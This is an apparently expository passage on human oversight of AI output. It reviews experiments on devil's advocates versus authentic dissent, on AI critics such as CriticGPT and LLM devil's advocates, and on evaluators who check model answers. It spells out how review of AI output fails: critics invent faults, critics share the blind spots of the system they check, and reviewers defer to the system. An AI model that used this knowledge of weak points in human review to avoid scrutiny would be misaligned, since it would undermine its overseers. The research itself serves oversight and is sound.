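An objection can also bring out *unshared information*, meaning facts that only one member of the group has. One caseworker has read the employer's letter about the back pay, and another knows the rule that excludes such payments. Neither fact alone is enough to overturn the refusal, and if all four caseworkers lean towards sending it, the meeting may end before anyone puts the two facts together.

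Finally, an objection makes the majority explain its reasons, and its members may then notice that those reasons are weak. Without an objection, majorities rarely lose. Nemeth tells Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90 per cent of the time. Most of those majorities may have been right, but the figure suggests that discussion seldom changes the outcome when the first majority is wrong.

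### Why listeners may shrug it off

People who hear a devil's advocate know the speaker is acting, so they don't have to wonder whether a sensible colleague has noticed something they missed. Nemeth adds that there is no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part, so listeners engage with the advocate differently. They may answer each objection with another reason for their own view and become more confident in it.

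Some of the discounting is rational. When the ordinary reviewer in the housing office's test batch objected, the answer was faulty in 20 of 36 cases, or 56 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the batch as a whole. If a devil's advocate has to object to every answer, the chance of a fault after an objection is still 20 per cent, so the objection alone is not evidence of a fault. Its content can help, but only if people listen to it.

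The advocate may not try very hard either. Business Standard's *Book Extract* on creating contrarian teams points out that an appointed advocate, unlike a genuine dissenter, has little to gain from challenging the majority zealously, and that insincere advocacy is likely to become "a mere formality". The group can still feel that it has done its duty by hearing the other side, which makes this ritual oversight if nothing else changes.

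### The same words with and without the assignment

In two experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues tested whether assigning someone to object weakens the objection. In the first, participants sat at a table in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight options in steps of $75,000, from at most $75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone began with a figure below $150,000.

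The experimenters wrote all the messages participants received. Each participant saw two other members agree with the low figure. The remaining member either agreed too, argued for a high figure out of conviction, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case file or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts that supported their original position. Nemeth concludes that devil's advocacy does the reverse of what it is meant to do. But the difference Nemeth describes shows only that an appointed objector is worse than a sincere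 one at producing balanced thinking, not that appointing one is worse than having no objector.

Listeners may discount a devil's advocate only because they assume that the advocate doesn't hold the view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by varying what the group knew about the advocate's opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the experimenters typed dissenting messages from a script. The group either didn't know what the devil's advocate thought, knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the dissenting arguments. For comparison, a sincere dissenter, whom nobody had asked to play a role, used the same script. Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored their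 number and quality.

Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference, regardless of what the group knew about their opinions.

The advocate who believed the script and the sincere dissenter had held the same view from the start, the group knew it, and both used the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked one of them to play devil's advocate. That request removed the benefit of dissent, and the group can't have been rationally discounting an insincere objection, because it knew the advocate was sincere. Nemeth's explanation is that even a sincere person playing a role doesn't show the courage and conviction of authentic dissent, and that listeners need to see this courage before they consider that they may be wrong.

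These experiments isolate the effect of the label well, because everything else was the same. They are less informative about which role catches more errors. Neither the injury case nor the management problem had a right answer, so we can't tell whether people who kept defending a low award were biased or correct. More solutions help a group that is short of ideas, but an overseer needs to know whether a given answer is faulty. Nemeth's account also gives no sample sizes. This matters for the finding that the three devil's advocates were equally ineffective, because small samples often show no significant difference even where one exists.

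The scripts also removed much of what distinguishes the roles in practice. A real devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly or run out of things to say, but a good one can ask questions and follow up on weak replies, which a script does not allow.

### Real disagreement when there is a right answer

To test whether dissent improves decisions, researchers need a problem with a known answer that the group is likely to miss. Psychologists use the *hidden profile*, in which the facts everyone has point to a wrong option and only the unshared facts reveal the best one. The employer's letter and the rule about back pay form a small hidden profile.

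Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, analysed 135 groups of three students who had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, and candidate C was the best.

| | Candidate C | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Complete file | 7 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |
| What each member saw | 3 good points, 3 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |

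Each member saw a different part of the file, memorised it and privately chose a candidate. In a trial run, 62 of 71 people who saw the complete file chose C, compared with 9 of 83 who saw only part of it. The experimenters then formed groups based on these private choices, so that members agreed in some groups and disagreed in others.

| Group before the discussion | Chose C |
|---|---|
| Every member had the complete file | 19 of 19 |
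| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

A dissenter who was right helped most, but even a dissenter with a different wrong answer seemed to help. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts, and its members stopped once they saw that their preferences matched. The longer discussions in groups that disagreed brought out more facts about candidate C, which accounted statistically for their better decisions. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

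It is less certain that a dissenter helps when they are wrong than when they are right. The difference between 2 of 28 and 12 of 46 only just reaches statistical significance, and an older experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) found no benefit. Groups with two opposing factions solved 12 per cent of the hidden profiles in that experiment, while groups expected to agree solved 24 per cent. But Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, and at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended pattern of opinions, according to a later calculation.

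The result for dissenters who were right has a weakness too. The experimenters couldn't assign anyone to prefer C, so they used people who already did. These people may have been better at weighing evidence or arguing, which would have helped their groups anyway.

A hidden profile also measures only half of what matters in oversight, because the shared facts always favour a wrong option. Anything that unsettles the group is therefore likely to help, and the task can't show whether a dissenter would also talk a group out of a right answer. Similarly, testing a reviewer only on faulty answers gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate. On this evidence, real disagreement helps people abandon a shared mistake, but it may do so by making them more willing to change their minds rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

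### Assigned and authentic dissent in the same experiment

None of those 135 groups had a devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared the two kinds of dissent in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Each group of three either agreed about a decision or was split two to one, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers observed whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

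Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because a split group is less sure of itself and more willing to read evidence against its favourite. An appointed objector doesn't create this doubt if everyone, including the objector, still agrees. How a group searches for evidence is closer to error detection than a list of thoughts is, since a caseworker who never opens the employer's letter can't discover the back pay. But a balanced search is only a step towards a correct decision.

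Real and assigned dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Groups with both a real split of opinion and a devil's advocate showed less of this tendency.

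The devil's advocate may have given people permission to voice disagreement they already felt. If so, appointing one would do most for a team whose members have private doubts and little for a team that sincerely agrees. This interpretation is plausible, but it is based on one experiment. It is also unclear how much of the change was an improvement, since persisting with an option that has lost money so far isn't always a mistake. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

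### Devil's advocates and hidden answers

An appointed dissenter should help with hidden profiles if the role makes people share what they know. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, tested a form of dialectical inquiry on 28 groups of three students. Each group worked on four problems, such as which flat to rent, with three options per problem. Half the groups talked freely. In the other half, each member argued for all three options in turn, spending three minutes on each, whatever they privately thought.

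The assigned advocates mentioned 44 per cent of the unshared facts, against 38 per cent in free discussion, and the gap had widened by the third and fourth problems. The procedure therefore brought out more information, especially with practice, but it did not significantly improve the decisions. On the first three problems, which were hidden profiles, groups overall chose the best option 7 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would have chosen it 33 per cent of the time. In 74 of 81 cases, the group chose what most of its members had wanted before the discussion. No group found the right answer unless at least one member had favoured it from the start.

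On the fourth problem, the facts each member saw already pointed to the best option, and 89 per cent of the groups chose it. Studies rarely test whether arguing on assignment talks groups out of a good decision, and here there was no sign that it did. But with 28 groups, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized overall effect on decisions, so it can't rule out either harm or benefit.

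Experienced decision-makers did little better. Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a version of the pilot problem, about hiring a manager, to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Some groups assigned each member a candidate to represent, and others filled in a table of pros and cons. The researchers analysed the two procedures together. Three of the 21 groups that used a procedure and reached a decision found the best candidate, compared with 5 of 21 groups that used neither procedure.

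The people who used a procedure were still more convinced that they had weighed the pros and cons, rating themselves 5.99 on a seven-point scale, against 5.44 for those in free discussion. This is the most direct evidence that a procedure can make people feel diligent without making them more accurate. They weren't more confident that their decision was right, though, so the false reassurance was limited. The researchers assigned whole meetings, rather than individual groups, to a procedure or to free discussion, and the mix of board members differed between the two.

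The experiment also shows that authentic dissent isn't always enough, even when the dissenter is right. In 16 groups, exactly one member privately preferred the best candidate, and only 2 of these groups chose that candidate. Among the students choosing a pilot, the best candidate had won in 26 of the 42 groups with a single supporter. The students had unlimited time, and the experimenters had told them that each member knew something the others didn't, whereas the board members had 15 minutes and no such warning. These differences might explain why a lone supporter had less influence on the boards, though nobody tested that.

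In one experiment, groups with a devil's advocate did make better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, used a murder mystery in which group members held different clues. They asked one member of each experimental group to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently (Roberto, 2012, *Devil's Advocates*).

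It may matter that this devil's advocate had to ask questions, while the members of the student and board groups had to argue for an option. Someone who asks "what do you know that we haven't heard?" can draw out a clue without knowing what it is. But this is a guess, because the researchers didn't observe what the devil's advocates did. Coffeng and colleagues also describe the effect as small and found in a subset of 25 groups, too few for firm conclusions. Waddell and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink when the answer is harder to uncover. A 2015 review by Sohrab and colleagues, which Coffeng and colleagues summarise, found no robust improvement in decisions about hidden profiles from devil's advocates or several other procedures.

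### Why older experiments favoured devil's advocates

In management research, devil's advocacy has a much better reputation. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and ordinary consensus-seeking in groups working on a business strategy. Both forms of structured conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, although people in the consensus groups were more satisfied. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also favoured devil's advocacy. These findings seem to conflict with later work, in which devil's advocates did poorly.

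How useful an appointed objector appears depends largely on the comparison group. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise the earlier research as showing that both techniques beat "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches", in which the decision-maker gets an expert's recommendation unchallenged. Nemeth compared the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. An appointed objector can therefore be better than no objector but still worse than a sincere one.

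The older comparison better matches how many offices oversee AI. A caseworker who receives only the system's answer is in much the same position as a manager who receives one unchallenged expert report. If the alternative is no objection at all, the evidence for appointing an objector is better than Nemeth's experiments suggest. But the reports in the older experiments didn't come from AI systems, and the effect on people who rely on such a system could differ.

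The experiments also measured different outcomes. A business strategy has no known correct answer, so "better" in the 1986 experiment meant higher ratings for the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. A devil's advocate who makes a group spell out its assumptions will probably raise those ratings, but may not make the group more likely to be right, which is what the hidden-profile tasks measured.

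Greitemeyer and colleagues point to another difference between older experiments and their own, which used rotating advocates. In the older experiments, all members of a group usually received the same information, so a devil's advocate could help each person make better use of facts they already had. In line with this, some early experiments had shown benefits even for individuals who merely read a written objection. Hidden profiles require members to exchange facts and then change their minds because of them. The assigned advocates in Greitemeyer's experiment got members to exchange facts but did not get them to change their minds.

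| Experiment | Assigned dissent compared with | Measure | Result for assigned dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues, 1986 | Seeking consensus | Rated recommendations and assumptions | Better |
| Nemeth and colleagues, 2001 | Sincere dissenter, same script | Number and quality of solutions | Worse |
| *Productive conflict in group decision making*, 2002 | Real split of opinion | Balanced search for information | Worse |
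| Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006 | Free discussion | Quality of the decision | No clear difference |
| Waddell and colleagues, 2013 | Free discussion | Quality of the decision | Better |
| Coffeng and colleagues, 2021 | Free discussion | Choosing the best option | No clear difference |

These differences explain most but not all of the conflict. The experiments of 2006, 2013 and 2021 all compared assigned dissent with free discussion and scored decisions about hidden profiles, yet only the murder mystery experiment showed a benefit. The wording of the role, the difficulty of the problem or chance might be responsible. Each experiment had only a few dozen groups, which is too few to tell.

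There are also doubts about the older experiments. In much of the early work, people read conflicting advice and then predicted an outcome from several clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order of the material affected the results, and questioned whether earlier researchers had applied the two techniques properly. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed middle managers over repeated sessions. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the techniques become more effective with practice, because people find it odd at first to argue for something they don't believe. Experiments with a single session may therefore underestimate how effective the techniques could be for a practised team.

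It is also unclear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students in groups without a leader, whereas the field studies involved practising managers in groups with a leader. Dialectical inquiry, the more elaborate technique, thus seems to work well in real organisations, but case studies rarely show what would have happened without it.

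### Appointing a dissenter or finding one

The housing office can appoint a devil's advocate, or it can look for people who already disagree and make it safe for them to object. The experiments favour looking for real disagreement first, mainly because it did better in direct comparisons and because a dissenter who happened to be right greatly raised the students' rate of correct decisions.

Research on real companies gives serious reason for caution. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined the results of earlier studies of disagreement among senior managers about a company's goals. Such disagreement went with worse relationships and disrupted the exchange of information, which had improved among the students. According to InnovationMap, the analysis covered 78 papers, nearly all of which had predicted that dissent would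 help.

The students all wanted the same thing, since a correct choice entered every member of the group in a prize draw, and the experiment ended after a single discussion. Senior managers, by contrast, have budgets and careers at stake, and a disagreement about strategy can last for years. Poor performance could also explain some of the association, since managers of a failing company have more to disagree about. Caseworkers reviewing a single claim are probably more like the students, because nobody's career depends on whether the cleaner is eligible. That could change if the office judges its staff by how fast they clear claims, or if the team leader chose the AI system.

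A devil's advocate doesn't reliably avoid such conflict either, as the murder mystery showed. Rice Business, writing about the same meta-analysis, advises chief executives to put effort into open-minded discussion and to keep vested interests and power from deciding the outcome. At the housing office, this could mean having the team leader speak last and sending an objection to the final reviewer in the dissenter's own words, even if the majority rejects it. These precautions are sensible, but the experiments on dissent didn't test them.

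Finding a dissenter is cheap if the office asks at the right moment. Each caseworker can write down a verdict before the discussion, and the office can then bring together people who differ. How many people it has to ask depends on how rare the right view is. In the trial run for the pilot problem, about 11 per cent of people with partial information preferred the best candidate. If people judge independently, the chance that a group of three includes at least one of them is

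1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.30,

and for eight people it is 1 − 0.89⁸ ≈ 0.61. Asking five more colleagues for a quick verdict roughly doubles the chance of finding someone who is right. But the calculation fails if everyone has the same reason to be wrong. In Greitemeyer's hidden profiles, all three members started out with the same wrong favourite in 76 per cent of cases. Caseworkers who are all anchored on the system's figure may be just as uniform, so the office should collect their verdicts first.

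When nobody disagrees, appointing someone to object seems reasonable for important cases, given how little harm the experiments found, provided that nobody treats the objection as proof of a thorough check. The details of the role probably matter. Roberto says that in other research, devil's advocates were more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ideas. Business Standard's extract recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead. For example, one caseworker could be responsible for the rules on exempt income and another for foreign payslips. Neither would have to argue a view they don't hold, and each would have a reason to share facts the others lack.

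Nemeth also describes a more demanding exercise at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After the firm has decided to buy a stock, it requires a memo on why the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write, and the writer has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get, but it is a single example with no comparison. Several days is far too long to spend on one rent claim, though an office might manage something similar before it adopts a new AI system.

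An organisation could also choose people who like to object. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item questionnaire that measures this tendency, developed through four studies with 1,481 people in total. A high score wouldn't show that someone is good at finding errors, since they may just have a low threshold for objecting. The office would learn more by testing candidates on old claims whose correct outcome it knows. It could then choose those who object to the wrong refusals but not to the right ones.

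## Deciding while an AI system raises the objections

An office that can't find a sincere dissenter can give the critic's job to an AI system and leave the decision to people. At the housing office, the four caseworkers might discuss the cleaner's refusal in a chat while a language model posts counterarguments. Or a caseworker working alone might open the file and find a model's list of possible mistakes.

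### What changes when the critic is a machine

An AI critic doesn't risk its standing in the group by objecting, and it can object to the two-hundredth claim as readily as to the first. It can also hide where an objection came from. If a junior caseworker privately tells the system about the employer's letter, the system can post the point as its own without telling the team leader who raised it.

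When an AI system raises the objections, the dissent is still assigned. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, hoped that a language model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but they told it which view to attack. Listeners therefore have much the same reason to discount the model's objections as they have with a person assigned to disagree.

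An AI critic that objects to everything also creates a lot of work. In the office's test batch, 160 of the 200 answers were sound, so the critic would raise 160 needless objections. If a caseworker needs five minutes to dismiss each one, that takes over 13 hours. The share of needless objections rises as the system under review improves.

The critic may also share the errors of the system it criticises. If one model calculates incomes without applying the rule about back pay, it will probably miss the mistake when it checks them. People can catch some of these errors. In *ELABORATION* (2025), a benchmark for people and language models writing competition programs together, automatic debugging fixed most syntax errors but did poorly on errors of meaning, such as wrong calculations and faulty logic. Human debugging helped considerably with those. This is a reason for the caseworker to keep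 looking for faults as well as ruling on the critic's list.

### Whether groups decide more accurately

Chiang and colleagues tested AI critics with 350 people in 120 groups that each started with three members. Every group predicted whether each of eight real defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw a prediction from an AI system named RiskComp, discussed the case by chat and voted.

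Some groups had no critic, and the rest had one of four critics running on GPT-3.5. Each critic argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view, and either posted three short challenges at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

Only the critic that criticized RiskComp and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a critic. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly 7 percentage points at most. It was only just significant (p = 0.047), and with four critics in the experiment, it may well be due to chance. None of the critics significantly reduced how often groups accepted RiskComp's wrong predictions, though that is the main purpose of a critic of an AI system.

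The researchers had deliberately removed Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes from RiskComp's training data. On the experiment's cases, RiskComp's predictions were right for 37.5 per cent of these defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others. The critic helped groups mainly with the others, whom RiskComp already judged more accurately. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the critic might do better with information about RiskComp's training data, which they hadn't given it.

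RiskComp was right in only about 56 per cent of the cases overall, so a critic that always argued against it supported the correct answer about 44 per cent of the time. Against a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same critic would support the wrong answer in 19 cases out of 20. The critic might still make people think harder, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would make them more accurate.

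An AI critic can also wait until an objection seems useful. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three people a hidden-profile task in which they chose the best of three candidates for a university post. After each chat message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how much it would help to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. If the highest rating was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that type of message. The devil's advocate rating went up when the group agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. GPT-5 didn't know the facts about the candidates or which one was best.

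Without this help, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (57 per cent), both when everyone saw the messages and when each member got private ones. Groups with shared messages also mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member had seen, compared with 1.7.

That is a large improvement, but most groups got summaries as well as a devil's advocate, so we can't tell how much the objections contributed. A group also counted as a failure if two members were right and one was wrong. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may come from persuading the last member of a group that was already mostly right.

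The task was also easier than many real ones because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the groups started with genuine disagreement. Four caseworkers who have all read "29,000" don't start with that disagreement, which is why they would need a devil's advocate.

### How people feel about the discussion

In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest rating of all five conditions. These groups faced a critic that argued against RiskComp and kept replying, the only critic that seemed to help. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without a critic did, at 3.8 against 4.4 on a five-point scale. The researchers suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. An office that chose a critic by surveying its staff would probably have rejected this one.

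Comfort also matters because people who feel unsafe around members with power over them may keep a correct objection to themselves. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 96 people in groups of four. In each group, three members played seniors and one played a junior. The seniors believed they controlled part of the junior's pay. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the groups then chose an employee to promote or a contractor to hire.

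Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it objections in private, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The juniors gave these average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
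|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Ordinary counterarguments made juniors more satisfied but did not make them feel safer. The anonymous channel made them feel worse on all three measures. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had proposed this channel in *Amplifying Minority Voices* as a way to make juniors feel safer, but they also warned that amplifying minority views without checking them could introduce new biases.

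The interviews suggest why it backfired. One senior said of the system's messages, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." When the system relayed a junior's sincere objection, it looked like one the system had been assigned to raise, and the junior then watched the seniors dismiss it. Juniors also had to wait for the system's next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then.

Only 12 juniors used each version, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported higher satisfaction with AI counterarguments among 48 people in 12 groups. But the juniors' scores for feeling safe with the AI are identical in the two papers, including the standard deviations, so the later paper probably includes the same groups and the two results should count as one.

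Neither paper can show whether the critic improved decisions, because the tasks had no right answer. In the larger experiment, about 80 per cent of decisions still matched what the seniors preferred. A junior who feels better about the meeting may have had no more influence on it. An office could instead post the objection with a note that an unnamed colleague wrote it. The seniors might take that more seriously, but the experiment didn't test it, and in a team of four it is easy to guess who wrote the objection.

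Some of an AI critic's benefit may not require AI. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to redesign a website for reporting potholes and other local problems. After a first draft, some students got objections from an AI system that argued on behalf of residents, city staff and other groups. Others read written steps for thinking through such conflicts, adapted from that system's instructions. The rest reflected on their drafts without either aid.

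Students who received AI objections and students who received written steps both reported reconsidering more, and made more improvements to their proposals, than students who only reflected. The AI group also came up with and discarded more ideas than the group with written steps. The researchers tracked changes to the proposals and asked students about their thinking, but didn't test whether the new websites would work better. A page of good questions may be enough if the aim is only to make people reconsider.

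### Real faults and invented faults

An AI critic can also help a single reviewer by listing the faults in an answer or a piece of code. The list may include *invented faults*, which are problems that aren't there. Checking them takes time, and a reviewer who believes one may "correct" an answer that was right. Counting only the real faults a critic finds therefore leaves out the harm done by invented ones.

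In an early OpenAI test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Some of these reviewers also saw eight criticisms from a language model, which they could adopt or edit. The writers of one set of summaries had deliberately planted a hard-to-spot flaw in each, and they later judged which of the reviewers' criticisms were valid.

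| Summaries with a planted flaw | Without AI criticisms | With AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With the AI's help, reviewers made about 0.50 more criticisms per summary, of which 0.34 were valid. This share, about two thirds, is nearly as high as among the criticisms people made unaided. If the help had only made reviewers more willing to criticize, the additional criticisms should have been valid clearly less often. The result therefore suggests that reviewers became better at telling real flaws from apparent ones, although the number of invalid criticisms also rose by about 70 per cent.

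All these summaries had a flaw, however, so the figures don't show how often reviewers would have objected to a sound one. The model had to produce a criticism even when an answer was perfect. On ordinary AI-written summaries, reviewers with help found something to criticise 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The researchers had no planted flaws to check these criticisms against, so reviewers may have found real problems or may just have become harsher.

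OpenAI later ran a more practical test, using code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs, then compared CriticGPT's reviews with those of other contractors. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

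CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems. Contractors who worked from its list of problems wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors without it. They found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, but they still reported nonexistent and trivial problems at a higher rate than contractors without the list.

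The contractors removed some of CriticGPT's false claims, so the pairs were better than CriticGPT alone at telling real faults from invented ones. It is less clear that CriticGPT made the contractors better at this. The pairs reported more real faults and more invented ones than contractors working alone, which would also happen if the contractors had simply become more willing to report faults. All the test code contained a known bug, so there was no measure of how often they reported faults in sound code, which could have settled the question.

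McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off with a setting that works much like a threshold. It made CriticGPT's reviews longer or shorter, and longer reviews caught more bugs but contained more false or trivial claims. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training a model, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each setting.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating, and in the rest they found no problem that serious. Without a criticism, a second reviewer gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24 per cent covers only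 answers in which it reported a problem, and because reading a criticism can itself make people harsher.

Invented faults can cancel the benefit of help. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers fixed bugs with or without a language model, and a tool for proving programs correct checked each fix. Programmers without the model did as well or better on most measures. Some of the model's suggestions looked reasonable but misled people. Complete beginners benefited on simple bugs, and experts in the programming language could save time. The sample was small, and the model was a general debugging aid rather than an assigned critic, so this is only indirect evidence about critics.

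That experiment used GPT-4o mini, and the two OpenAI studies used even older models. Critics built on the models of late 2026 should find far more real faults, and they may invent faults at a different rate. An office that wants to use one would have to measure both rates again, on a batch that includes sound answers.

### Writing a judgment before reading the critic

CriticGPT's comments were already in the form when the contractors began their reviews. They often kept or deleted these comments but added their own less often. A good list leaves less to add, but a ready-made list may also stop people from looking for other faults. Reviewers who first write down their own verdict and the worst fault they can find will at least have searched once without the critic's influence.

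None of these experiments tested whether writing first works better, because none had a comparison group that saw the critic first. Chiang and colleagues and Córdova and colleagues had everyone make a choice before the discussion, and Han and Martelaro's students all drafted a proposal before getting any criticism. The case for writing first therefore depends on general research on anchoring.

Reviewers have the most reason to write down their own judgment before reading the critic's objections when they could find the fault unaided and the critic might share the system's blind spots, for instance because both are the same model. An experienced caseworker should write down an income figure before opening the critic's list. The case is weaker for someone who can't judge the answer without help, such as a caseworker with no training in tax law. Their first guess would add little, and after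 writing it down they may read the critic's list mainly to defend that guess.

Writing a full review before reading each list of objections would take a lot of time if each review took 50 minutes, as the code reviews did. Writing down a verdict, a confidence rating and one suspected fault would take much less. The office could also run the missing experiment itself, using old claims whose correct outcome it knows. Half the caseworkers, chosen at random, would write their own assessment first, and the other half would read the critic's objections first. The office would then compare how many wrong refusals each half caught and how many sound refusals they overturned.

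## Evaluating a model's answer after seeing it

Most people who check AI output have no critic, human or AI, to point out possible faults. They are plain evaluators, with only the question, the model's answer and whatever they can look up.

### From the question to the verdict

The evaluator reads the question and the model's answer, checks the answer and gives a verdict. Anchoring can begin as soon as the evaluator sees the answer.

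Confirmation bias enters mainly during the check, because the caseworker chooses what to look up and when to stop. Adding up the cleaner's payslips will confirm the system's figure of 29,000. The caseworker can find the mistake only by asking which payments count.

Automation bias can affect a review most when the reviewer decides on a verdict. A caseworker who has found nothing conclusive may defer to the system, remembering that it is usually right. Deferring is often sensible at that point, but the office then learns nothing from the verdict beyond what the system's answer already showed.

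### Two experiments with a model that was right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues tested this role in two experiments. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and most of them were not experts in any of these subjects.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they recorded a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat without using the internet, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had asked the model the same questions beforehand, and it got exactly one of each person's four wrong. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting.

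The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was three times, first on their own, then after reading GPT-4's answer and explanation, and finally after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them, chosen at random, also got guidelines from GPT-4, which listed six things to look up that might show whether its answer was right.

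| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Preliminary experiment** | |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| People's first guess | 55% |
| People after chatting with the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and chatting | 73% |
| **Main experiment** | |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with its answer and their own research | 74% |
| The same, with research guidelines | 73% |
| Ten people who did research without any AI | 73% |

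Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 per cent, and no group did better. In the main experiment, each person spent about 16 hours on research and scored roughly the same as the model had on its own.

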